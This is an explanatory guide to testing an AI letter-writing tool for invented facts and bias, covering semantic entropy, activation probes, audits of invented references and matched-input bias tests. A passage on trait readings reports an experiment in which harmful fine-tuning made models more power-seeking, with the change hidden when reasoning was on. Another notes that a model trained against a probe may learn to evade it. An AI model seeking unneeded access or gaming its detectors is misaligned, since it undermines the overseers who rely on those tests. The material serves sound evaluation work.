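The first column of results is for the smaller collection of 110 documents; the larger one had 369. GLM-4.5 and Qwen3-Next-80B were almost equally good at finding facts in the documents, but only one of them often made facts up. A tester therefore has to measure how well a model finds facts separately from how often it invents them.

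Qwen3-Next-80B's apparent improvement on the larger collection probably didn't come from having more documents. The smaller collection had only about 11 unanswerable questions, each asked eight times, so a few unusual questions could change the rate a lot. Roig's separate analysis of ten models used 300 questions per collection, which makes it a better basis for comparison.

Newer models can do very well at this kind of task. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani) tested models by asking about a statistic that did not appear in a long document. In results updated in August 2026, GPT-5.5 avoided making up evidence 98.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so its result is not directly comparable.

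To test the letter tool in this way, the company could invent 300 employees, perhaps half of them with an award, store their achievements in a database, and generate notes and performance reviews from it. Software could then look for awards, dates and amounts in the letters and compare them with the database, although a person or an AI judge would have to check looser claims such as "she transformed the department". Adding a colleague's review to some of the files would show whether the tool gives one person credit for another's work.

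Invented documents are likely to be tidier than real ones, and Roig accepts that a good score does not guarantee good results in practice. Invented names may also make the test too easy. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models declined to answer more often when an artwork or research paper was made up than when it was real but obscure. A tool might therefore invent less about a fictional employee than about a real one whose name it partly recognizes. The company should also check a sample of letters written from real notes.

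## Using the model's own signals: repeated answers and internal probes

When a tester has no source to check a claim against, or no time to look for one, the model can still provide clues about which claims are likely to be wrong. Anyone can ask it the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. A tester with access to the weights can also read the activations, the numbers the model computes as it writes. Neither method can establish that a claim is true, so both are most useful for deciding which claims to check first.

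### Asking the same question ten times

Suppose Anna's notes mention a professional certificate, and the tool adds from the model's general knowledge that it requires two exams. It requires three. The notes don't include the number of exams, but the tester can ask the model for it ten times. The model might answer "two" six times, "three" three times and "four" once.

Semantic entropy expresses this disagreement as a number. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, first group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "two exams" and "you have to pass two exams" count as one meaning. A second language model makes these judgments. The formula is then:

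semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability that an answer has meaning c. If the endpoint returns only text, the tester can use each group's share of the answers instead, which worked about as well in the researchers' tests. For groups of six, three and one:

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30 nats.

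Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average detection score, the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a right one, was 0.79. Guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary entropy, which doesn't group answers by meaning, scored 0.69.

A letter makes many claims, so the tester has to turn each one into a question. The researchers did this with 150 claims from 21 biographies written by GPT-4. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The average entropy across the questions identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

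The wording of the questions matters. "Which award did Anna win?" implies that there was an award and may prompt the model to invent the same one every time, while "Did Anna win any awards?" lets it answer no.

High entropy doesn't prove that a claim is false, either. In one of the researchers' examples, the model sometimes gave a television service's launch date as 1998 and sometimes as October 1, 1998. The method counted these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. A question such as "What is Anna's greatest strength?" can also produce high entropy because it has several good answers.

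The researchers had the models answer questions from memory. Some question sets came with reference passages, but the researchers left the passages out because the models made too few mistakes with them. The results are therefore limited evidence of how well the method works on letters written from notes. When the notes cover a claim, checking the claim against them is more direct.

### Mistakes that the model repeats

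If all ten answers wrongly give two exams, the semantic entropy is zero, as it would be if all ten were correct. The method measures disagreement, so it misses any mistake that the model makes every time. Ten matching answers are also weak evidence that the model always gives the same answer, because a model that answers differently 5% of the time will still produce ten matching answers about 60% of the time.

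In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the problem on four open models. They called an error consistent if 15 new answers all had the same meaning as the original wrong one. Semantic entropy had detection scores of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on consistent ones. It fails on consistent errors almost by definition, but methods that don't compare answers also did worse on them. Internal probes, for example, scored 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on consistent ones.

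Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more. An update could therefore make a tool's answers more stable without removing the errors that are hardest to find.

A second model can help, because different models tend to make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. When Tan and colleagues had a second model read each answer and added a probe of its activations, the scores on consistent errors rose to between 0.81 and 0.93.

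In long texts, one invention can also make the next one look more certain. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied runs of consecutive unsupported claims in answers from four small Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims in a run than on the first, and there were almost four times as many later claims as first ones. Models build on their own earlier mistakes, so once a letter contains an invented Employee of the Year award, for example, the model may add the year with low entropy. A tester who finds one suspicious claim should therefore check the claims after it, even if their entropy is low.

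### Asking the question in different words

Repeating a question word for word can't show whether the model would answer correctly if asked differently. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use rephrasing to sort wrong answers into three types. They start with a question the model got wrong, then try other wordings, instructions and sampling settings without adding hints.

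| What the other versions produce | Label | Example for the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one correct answer | Semantic illusion | One wording gets "three exams" |
| No correct answer, but at least one expression of doubt | Expressed uncertainty | One wording gets "I'm not sure" |
| Only confident wrong answers | Confabulation | Every wording gets a wrong number |

The labels are meant to suggest a remedy. A better prompt may fix a semantic illusion, whereas fixing a confabulation probably requires information that the model lacks or can't reach. Kim and colleagues tried 30 wordings and found that labels based on about ten agreed well with labels based on all 30 (a kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). They recommend ten as a default.

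Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" differently, to mean wrong answers that change arbitrarily from run to run. Their example is a model that sometimes names the correct target of a drug and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues would call that a semantic illusion.

Kim and colleagues then re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using trivia questions and two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Seven of the methods use some measure of the model's uncertainty as a warning sign. The table shows the average results for those seven, first with ordinary instructions and then with an added instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know".

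| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary instructions** | | | |
| Share of wrong answers | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Missed by the detectors | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Corrected, of those detected | 4% | 30% | 0% |
| **"I don't know" invited** | | | |
| Share of wrong answers | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Missed by the detectors | 50% | 36% | 31% |
| Corrected, of those detected | 2% | 30% | 0.4% |

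The clearest difference is in correction, where the methods fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but almost none of the confabulations. Of the 14 methods, only those that used outside information corrected a meaningful share of confabulations, about 20%.

The detection results are less certain. Miss rates varied by roughly 20 to 35 percentage points between methods, so a gap of a few points between averages means little. The 50% miss rate is also based on only the 4% of errors that the models still asserted when told they could admit ignorance. Methods that read activations detected confabulations better than those that relied on expressed doubt or agreement between answers, but only four methods read activations.

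The labels also depend on which wordings the tester tries. Trying more can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured rate of confabulation is an upper limit. For the typical semantic illusion, only 13% to 17% of the 30 wordings produced a correct answer. If each wording had an independent 15% chance of success, a tester who tried only ten would see them all fail about 20% of the time and would wrongly label the error a confabulation.

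Lucky guesses cause the opposite mistake. A model that picks at random among four plausible answers has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. The scheme would then count the question as one the model can answer.

The label for expressed uncertainty is the least suited to a writing tool. A question gets this label if the model expresses doubt under any version of the prompt, even if its original answer was confident, and Kim and colleagues do not count these errors as hallucinations. But a letter that wrongly gives two exams misleads its reader, whatever the model would have answered to another prompt. The tester should count the original sentence as an error and use the label only to choose a remedy.

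The same researchers audited 91 papers from five major conferences that had "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% counted any factual error, 21% counted text that was unfaithful to a source, and 4% counted text that contradicted itself. Hallucination rates from different papers therefore often can't be compared. Of the 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. Fifteen percent of the papers concluded that models needed outside knowledge, but most of these had never tested whether rephrasing the question would fix the error.

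### How to train an internal probe

At each layer of a model, the activations for each token form a long list of numbers. The simplest internal probe, described in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) and elsewhere, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total to a probability. With a constant b included, the formula is:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations and w is the list of weights. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there are only two, with h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. The total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the probe gives a probability of 0.82 that the claim is false.

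Training takes four steps:

1. Collect text written by the model and label its claims true or false by checking them against sources.
2. Run the text through the model and save the activations from a chosen layer and position. Activations from just before an answer begins can give an early warning, while those from after it also reflect what the model wrote.
3. Adjust w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The model itself does not change.
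4. Choose the layer and the alarm threshold on a second set of texts, then measure accuracy on a third. All claims from one letter should stay in the same set.

The probe will use any pattern that separates the two labels. If the false claims in the training data contain more dates than the true ones, it may learn to detect dates instead of falsehood. Testing it on pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are true would reveal this. Another test is to train a second classifier on surface features alone, such as length and the presence of numbers. If the probe does no better than that classifier, it may have learned only those features. As a check on the procedure, a probe trained on randomly shuffled labels should do no better than chance on new text.

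The most demanding control is to test a probe on a different kind of data from the kind it was trained on. When Tan and colleagues did this with a second question set, the scores for consistent errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79. So a company that trains a probe on trivia questions can't assume it will work on recommendation letters.

A probe can pass these tests even if the model does not use the property the probe detects, because some of the information in the activations may have no effect on the next word. To look for an effect, researchers change the activations along the probe's direction, a technique called steering, and see whether the output changes as expected.

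*Detection Without Correction* (2026) tried this on seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion weights. Probes detected hallucinations better than chance in the larger models, but steering along the probe's direction did not correct them in any of the seven. A different direction might still work. Other researchers have found directions that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones and affect whether a model answers or declines.

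### Probes for hallucinations in long text

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates, citations and similar details as a model writes them. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labeled the details in each answer, and each token received the label of its detail. Each detail was scored by its highest-scoring token, because often only one part is wrong, such as the last digits of a year.

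The researchers also tested perplexity, a signal that takes little compute and is based on how improbable the model's own tokens were on average. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column shows the share of invented details in general long answers that each method caught when it wrongly flagged 10% of the sound details.

| Method | Score: general long answers | Score: long medical answers | Score: short trivia answers | Inventions caught |
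|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 39% |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 65% |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 72% |

The probes did much better than the other methods on long text, even on medical questions, which were not in their training data. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long ones, so labeling long text was worthwhile. The LoRA version also trains a small set of weights added to the model. This can change what the model writes, but the researchers could keep the change very small with little loss of accuracy.

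These results are still not good enough for an automatic filter. Suppose 4% of the details in a company's letters are false. Among 1,000 details, the best probe would catch 29 of the 40 false ones but also flag 96 accurate ones, so only 23% of its warnings would be correct. This problem is easy to miss on test sets, which often contain many more errors. In one test set used in *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), 59% of the tokens belonged to hallucinations. If 59% of the details in the letters were false, about 91% of the same probe's warnings would be correct.

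Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping an answer whenever the probe flagged a possible hallucination. Stopping enough answers to meaningfully reduce hallucinations also removed about half of the correct ones.

Errors in Claude's labels limit what the probes' scores can show. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. When the researchers planted errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labeling process caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Since the same process labeled the test data, a probe's score partly measures how well it reproduces Claude's mistakes.

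Another limitation is that these probes target false details about the world, not contradictions between a letter and its notes. They could miss a sentence that credits Anna with a colleague's project if all its names and dates are real. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a score of 0.733 for ReDeEP, a method that uses the activations of a stand-in model, on answers written from supplied documents. That task is closer to the letter tool's. The score is well below those of Obeso and colleagues' probes, though the test data differ.

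Simpler signals sometimes beat probes. In *Detection Without Correction*, the model's confidence in its output outperformed a probe for every model tested with more than 410 million weights. Those models were smaller than Llama 3.3 70B, and the methods and data differed, so the two results don't directly conflict. A company should compare any probe with perplexity on its own letters before taking on the extra work.

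A trained probe takes little compute to run. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, describes probes for 29 open models that produce a hallucination score at every token and add less than 0.5% overhead to serving the model. Most of the available training data has labels only for whole answers, so the method has to learn which tokens are responsible. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion* notes that probes generally perform worse at locating individual tokens than at judging whole answers.

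A company that uses a closed model can't access its activations, but it can run the finished letters through an open model and probe that one. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, probes usually scored only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on text generated by a different model from the one being probed. This suggests that they mostly rely on signs of error in the text and on what the probed model has learned about the world, rather than on information found only in the generating model's activations. They did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because it included correct facts that the probed model had not learned. A small open model may therefore be poorly suited to checking letters from a leading closed one.

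Developers can also use probes to improve a model. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes probes that find invented details and others that grade the corrections. A developer who uses a probe to train a model needs a separate method to measure the result, because the model might learn to avoid the pattern the probe detects without making fewer errors.

### What a probe can show about social bias

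The best-known early evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represented words in older language software. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues found a direction in them that separated "he" from "she" and also ordered occupations from stereotypically male to stereotypically female. In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg showed that they could still recover the stereotypes after others had tried to remove that direction. A probe that no longer detects bias is therefore weak evidence that the bias is gone.

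Finding gender in a modern model's activations is also weak evidence of bias, because the model needs to represent Anna's gender to write "she" correctly. The model would be biased if the same information made it less likely to write that Anna led the project. To test this, a researcher could alter the gender information in the activations, keep the notes fixed, and see whether the letter gives Anna more or less credit. The result would apply only to that model and those notes. To measure bias in the finished product, a tester still has to compare the letters it writes.

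### Reading a change in a model's traits

Researchers can also use activations to look for changes in broad traits, such as flattery or dishonesty. They collect responses that show a trait and responses that do not, then find the direction in the activations that separates the two groups, for example by subtracting one group's average activations from the other's. They then measure how far the activations of a new version of the model have moved in that direction. Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are directions of this kind.

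In October 2026, Kaplan used this method alongside ordinary behavioral tests on two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning step. Kaplan trained versions of each on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice. The behavioral test, which was unrelated to medicine, measured whether the model would accept more resources, access or influence than its task required. Declining counted as the aligned answer.

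The next table compares each version with one trained only on correct advice. The first row shows how far Qwen's activations moved along a direction for power-seeking, as a percentage of the movement in the fully harmful version. The other rows show the change in the share of aligned answers, in percentage points.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
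| Qwen: internal reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |
| Qwen: answers, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen: answers, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama: answers | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers showed no detectable change until 90% of the training data was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave far fewer aligned answers, and the drop grew as the internal reading increased. Medical advice followed the same pattern. The version trained on 75% harmful data gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

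In a separate run of the 75% version, allowing the model 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drop from 21 points to 5. Its reasoning was aligned about as often as its answers, so it did not seem to be reasoning its way to bad answers and then concealing them. Kaplan suggests that the training may have affected mainly direct answers, since the examples contained no reasoning, or that reasoning may have allowed the model's original safety training to take effect again. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

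The internal reading was sensitive, but it also responded to harmless training. The Qwen version trained only on correct advice moved along the power-seeking direction, although its answers became no less aligned. That shift was about twice the size of the extra shift that harmful advice caused. Without this version for comparison, Kaplan could have mistaken an ordinary effect of training for a harmful one. Repeating the training with a different random seed also changed some readings by about 20% of the full shift. Changing the test prompts moved them by only 1% to 3%, so error bars based on the prompts alone would have been much too narrow.

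The experiment is a good reason to test a writing tool at every reasoning setting it uses or might switch to. These settings can change, as when Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in its coding product in spring 2026. A tool can pass with reasoning on and fail after someone shortens the reasoning to save money. A company without access to activations can still run its frozen notes with reasoning on and off, if the provider allows it.

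Kaplan deliberately changed two small models and did not test letters, so the experiment does not show that updates to commercial models cause hidden changes of this kind, or that reasoning would hide a rise in invented awards or gender bias. A change in activations also does not show that a tool's letters have become worse. A company that hosts an open model can compare the activations of an old and a new version, but it will rarely have a harmless version of the same update as a control. If the readings change, it should run the frozen notes through both versions at each reasoning setting and score the letters.

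## Counting invented references in published writing

Most claims in published text take expert judgment to check, so researchers rarely know how many hallucinations reach print. Invented references are the easiest hallucinations to count because a cited work either exists or doesn't, its title and authors appear in a predictable place, and public databases list most academic publications. Software can therefore check millions of references, although it can't easily tell whether a real source supports the claim it's cited for.

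### The steps of an audit

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical articles. Their audit had five steps:

1. Extract the references and pick out each title. For 61% of the arXiv papers, the researchers could use the authors' own source files, which are cleaner than PDFs.
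2. Search for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large indexes of academic work. This matched 95.1% of the references.
3. Clean up the rest. A language model removed entries that were not academic works, which cut the unmatched share from 4.9% to 2.33%. It then extracted the remaining titles again, and a new search cut the share to 1.54%.
4. Search Google Scholar for whatever is left. The researchers accepted a reference if the work turned up or if several papers cited the same title.
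5. Check a sample by hand to learn why real works fail to match.

The cleaning matters because the 4.9% left after the first search is more than ten times the final estimated rate of invented references in any archive except SSRN.

Even the most suspicious cases need a human check. For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), the journal *Nature* and the company Grounded AI screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025. Journalists then checked the 100 that looked most suspicious. In 65, at least one reference did not seem to exist. The references were genuine in 22, and the remaining 13 were unclear.

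Some references don't match a database because the database is wrong. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) examined 828 references from computing education papers that listed different authors from the publisher's records. In 229 cases, the printed reference was correct and the error was in the publisher's data.

### Estimating the excess over a baseline

Nobody can check 111 million references by hand, so Zhao and colleagues do not try to decide which ones are invented. They compare the share of unmatched references with the share before language models came into wide use:

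estimated invented rate = unmatched rate now − unmatched rate before 2023

Suppose an auditor can't match 50 of 10,000 references from 2022 and 90 of 10,000 from 2025. If ordinary matching failures still account for 50, the other 40 are probably invented, a rate of 0.4%. The auditor doesn't know which 40, so each of the 90 has a 44% chance of being invented, and this method can't support an accusation against a particular author.

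Zhao and colleagues use a regression to make this comparison over time. These are their estimates for August 2025:

| Archive | Main fields | Invented share of references | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 0.27% | 8,140 |

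If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. That number is less precise than it looks, because almost two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers checked only a tenth of recent papers and evidently scaled up the result.

The invented references are spread thinly over many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of the references are unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half are unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This is more consistent with authors accepting a few of a model's suggestions without checking them than with a few people posting wholly fabricated papers.

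### Do ordinary matching errors stay constant?

The method depends on ordinary failures staying at 50 per 10,000. If they rose to 60, only 30 of the 90 unmatched references would be invented, and the estimate of 40 would be a third too high. This could happen if authors cited more blog posts, software and very recent preprints, which indexes often lack. If the indexes improved and ordinary failures fell to 40, the estimate would be too low.

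The estimates are small, so small shifts in the rate of ordinary failures matter. A rise of 0.1 percentage points would account for about a quarter of the arXiv estimate and half of the bioRxiv one, but only a twentieth of the SSRN one.

There is good evidence that most of the increase is real. The unmatched rate was fairly stable from 2020 to late 2022 in all four archives, even though their papers come in different formats. It was also higher in arXiv fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44).

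A separate audit, *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. The team ran software on 56,381 papers from AI and computer security conferences, then checked all 2,530 flagged references by hand. Between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had at least one invalid reference each year from 2020 to 2024, rising to 1.61% in 2025. Because people looked for each flagged work, the jump can't easily be explained by software failing to find real works. However, Zhao and colleagues' excess begins in 2023, and these conferences show no clear rise before 2025, so the earliest part of that excess is less certain.

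An audit of language technology conferences allows a more direct test of the assumption. For *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) collected all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences. Their software flagged 2,950 papers that had at least one reference it couldn't match. The researchers then checked the unmatched references in each flagged paper until they found an invented one or had checked them all.

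| | 2024 | 2025 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers the software flagged | 14.3% | 18.1% | 3.8 points |
| Papers with a confirmed invented reference | 0.3% | 2.6% | 2.3 points |

The rise in flagged papers was about 60% larger than the rise in confirmed ones. It would have been no larger if ordinary failures had stayed constant and the human checks had caught every invented reference. Ordinary failures may have increased, or the researchers may have missed some invented references because they gave papers the benefit of the doubt. The 60% figure does not apply to Zhao and colleagues' estimates, because their cleaning and extra searches remove many more ordinary failures. But it is a good reason to check random samples of unmatched references by hand, from both before and after 2023.

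An auditor could also run a null test by using 2020 and 2021 as the baseline and estimating the "excess" for 2022, which should be close to zero.

The count can also be too low. Sakai and colleagues found that a nonexistent paper about attacks on language models had a Google Scholar entry and that other papers had cited it. Once several papers copy an invented reference, the fourth step of Zhao and colleagues' audit may classify it as real.

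### Who gets credit for invented work

Many invented references name real researchers. Zhao and colleagues looked up the authors named in arXiv references and compared those in invented references with those in real references from the same month and field. The real researchers named in invented references had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in real ones. Male names were also 6.4 percentage points more common in the invented references, which implies a share of about 91%, compared with about 84% in the real ones.

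The researchers call the gender result suggestive. It may also reflect which authors rely on AI. Those who cite invented work tend to be less experienced and might favor famous names anyway. On arXiv, senior authors on such papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those in a comparison group. The valid references in these papers also leaned toward prominent researchers. Separating the model's contribution from the authors' would require a matched-input audit.

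### How 17.0% became 0.14%

In January 2026, *The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026) reported that 939 of the 5,514 references (17.0%) in 50 survey papers about language models and generative AI were "phantoms" that could not be traced. In November, after a reader's question, İlter published a new audit of the same papers, using the authors' source files and judging 326 unsettled references individually. The new audit found only 13 invented or probably invented references, about 0.14%.

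None of the original 939 phantoms was among the 13. The new audit traced them as follows:

| What the 939 phantoms were | Number |
|---|---|
| Real works that software could verify | 652 |
| Real works with a wrong detail, non-academic sources, or entries left unchecked | 42 |
| Cases İlter judged by hand, none of them invented | 37 |
| Text with no matching entry in the reference lists | 208 |

Most of the errors came from reading PDFs. The first version of the program looked up each DOI it found, a permanent code that identifies a publication. When the PDF software lost the space after a DOI, the program treated the next words as part of the code, and the lookup failed. Of the 154 DOIs that this version reported as broken links, 116 had extra text attached and 33 had been cut short. The other five looked complete.

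Some titles also lost the spaces between their words, so they no longer matched the database. The first version attributed 737 of the phantoms to such parsing errors but still counted them in the headline figure. Without them, the rate would have been 3.7%. The 208 entries with no counterpart were probably pieces of tables, captions and broken lines that the program mistook for references.

The program also extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers. Those papers contained a third of all the references and nine of the 13 invented ones, but some of the original statistics counted them as papers with no invented references. The first version raised hundreds of false alarms and missed all 13 invented references.

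Two of the paper's broader conclusions also failed, and İlter has withdrawn them. The paper described a flat trend over 16 months as a stable "equilibrium of decay", but the papers it examined covered only about four and a half months. It also called 17.0% a lower bound, on the grounds that some of the unclassified references were probably invented too.

The new figure is much more credible, but it rests on one person's judgments and only 13 cases. Treating those cases as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.08% to 0.24%, but the true uncertainty is larger because the invented references cluster in a few papers. The rate is lower than Zhao and colleagues' 0.39% for arXiv, even though researchers who write about language models presumably use them often. İlter's stricter standard, which counts only demonstrably invented references, may explain part of the gap. Still, the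 lower rate gives some reason to doubt Zhao and colleagues' view that their estimates are very likely a lower bound.

### References assembled from real parts

Nine of İlter's 13 cases were chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. Denny and colleagues give the example of a published paper that cites "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be" with the correct conference and DOI, but attributes it to David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox, who are prominent in the field but did not write it. Of the 30 invented references that Denny and colleagues confirmed, 17 were chimeric.

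Each of the usual automatic checks has a gap that a chimeric reference can slip through:

- A title search accepts the example above because the title is real. If the title is slightly altered, the software may treat the difference as a typing error.
- A DOI check confirms only that the code leads somewhere. Two of İlter's chimeric references carried the correct arXiv number of the work they distorted.
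- An author check works only if the software has already found the real work. In İlter's audit, five of the nine chimeric references had titles so altered that the search found nothing, and the software classed two others as variants of a real title. Comparing authors singled out only two.

Stricter checks catch more bad references but also flag many sound ones. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five checking tools on 104 references, of which 33 had serious problems. RefChecker, the most sensitive tool, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker, which had the fewest false alarms, still flagged 20 sound references and missed 15 bad ones.

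As with internal probes, false alarms outnumber correct detections when errors are rare. If 40 of 10,000 references were invented, RefChecker would catch about 39 of them and wrongly flag about 5,000 genuine references. It was tested on only a few documents, which were probably harder than average, so its false-alarm rate may be lower on others.

Several warnings in one paper are stronger evidence of an invented reference than a single warning. Sakai and colleagues found invented references in only 5% of papers where their software flagged one reference, but in 77% of papers where it flagged four or more. An editor with limited time should start with papers that have at least four flags.

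### Why audits of the same literature disagree

*Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet* by Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), reports an audit of biomedical papers from PubMed Central published between January 2023 and February 2026. The audit found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

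This is a steep rise, but the rate is far below Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive. Topaz and colleagues found about 51 invented references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. Zhao and colleagues' estimate of 0.27% of references works out to roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, since papers in their sample averaged 51 references each.

A likely reason is that Topaz and colleagues checked only the 77% of references that carried a PubMed number. An invented paper has no PubMed number of its own, so the audit could include it only if its reference carried another work's number. The researchers found that 91% of a sample of their system's findings were correct, but they did not measure how many invented references it missed. Zhao and colleagues' method can overcount, because it treats any increase in ordinary matching failures as invention. The true rate probably lies between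 the two estimates.

AI writing tools may not be the only cause of the rise in fake references reported in the Lancet letter. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the researchers also mention changes in journal indexing and more activity by paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts.

Audits of a single conference can differ just as much. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) uses data from the company GPTZero, whose staff confirmed 100 invented references in 53 (1.1%) of 4,841 papers from the AI conference NeurIPS in 2025. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) found that about 5% of papers from the same conference had at least two likely invented references. They used RefChecker with an additional web search and counted real titles with substantially wrong author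 lists as well as works that don't exist.

### Why these rates are not a model's rate

Readers might take 0.39% to mean that language models invent one reference in 250. When Xu and colleagues asked 13 models to supply references in 40 areas of computer science, the models invented between 14% and 95% of them. The published rate is much lower because it depends on three things:

published rate = share of references taken from a model × share of those that are invented × share of invented ones that survive checking

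Suppose authors take 10% of their references from a model, the model invents 20% of those, and 20% of the invented references survive to publication. The published rate of invented references is 0.4%. It would also be 0.4% if authors took 2% of their references from a model that invented 40% of them, and 50% of the invented ones survived. An audit of published papers can't distinguish between these cases.

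The published rate can rise even as models improve. In the first case, if a better model invented only 10% of the references it produced but authors used it for 30% of their references, the published rate would rise from 0.4% to 0.6%.

It is also unclear how many invented references publishers remove before publication. Naddaf and Quill report that Grounded AI's tool flags about ten times as many references in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers catch most of them. But when Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Both findings may be right, because the second excludes manuscripts that journals rejected.

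Some false references don't come from a model. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a well-known paper in 16 publications. The error probably came from the "cite" button on a website that conferences use for peer review.

Xu and colleagues' high rates don't reflect ordinary use either, because they asked for a fixed number of references on each topic. To measure a particular writing tool, a tester has to give it realistic prompts and check every reference in its output before anyone edits the text. For the letter tool, the prompts could be notes about employees who have published research, with only a short description of each publication. The tester would then compare each title, author list and date in the letters with the real publication, and count a real paper with an invented coauthor as an error.

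## Auditing generated text for bias with matched inputs

Matched-input audits, which compare a tool's outputs when only a cue such as a name changes, come from field experiments on hiring. In a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with names common among White Americans got 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan's *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). A later experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies found a gap of 1.6 points.

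The researchers chose which name went on which résumé, so differences in qualifications could not explain the gap. A writing tool allows a closer comparison because it can write about Anna Novak and Adam Novak from the same notes hundreds of times, whereas an employer would notice the same résumé arriving twice. This comparison does not show whether any difference is larger than the one in a reference, such as human writing.

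### Running the audit on the letter tool

An audit of the letter tool has six steps:

1. Choose the cue. For gender, this could be first names and pronouns, with at least a dozen names per group.
2. Write balanced notes. Each set should mention both achievements and cooperation, and nothing in it should hint at the employee's gender.
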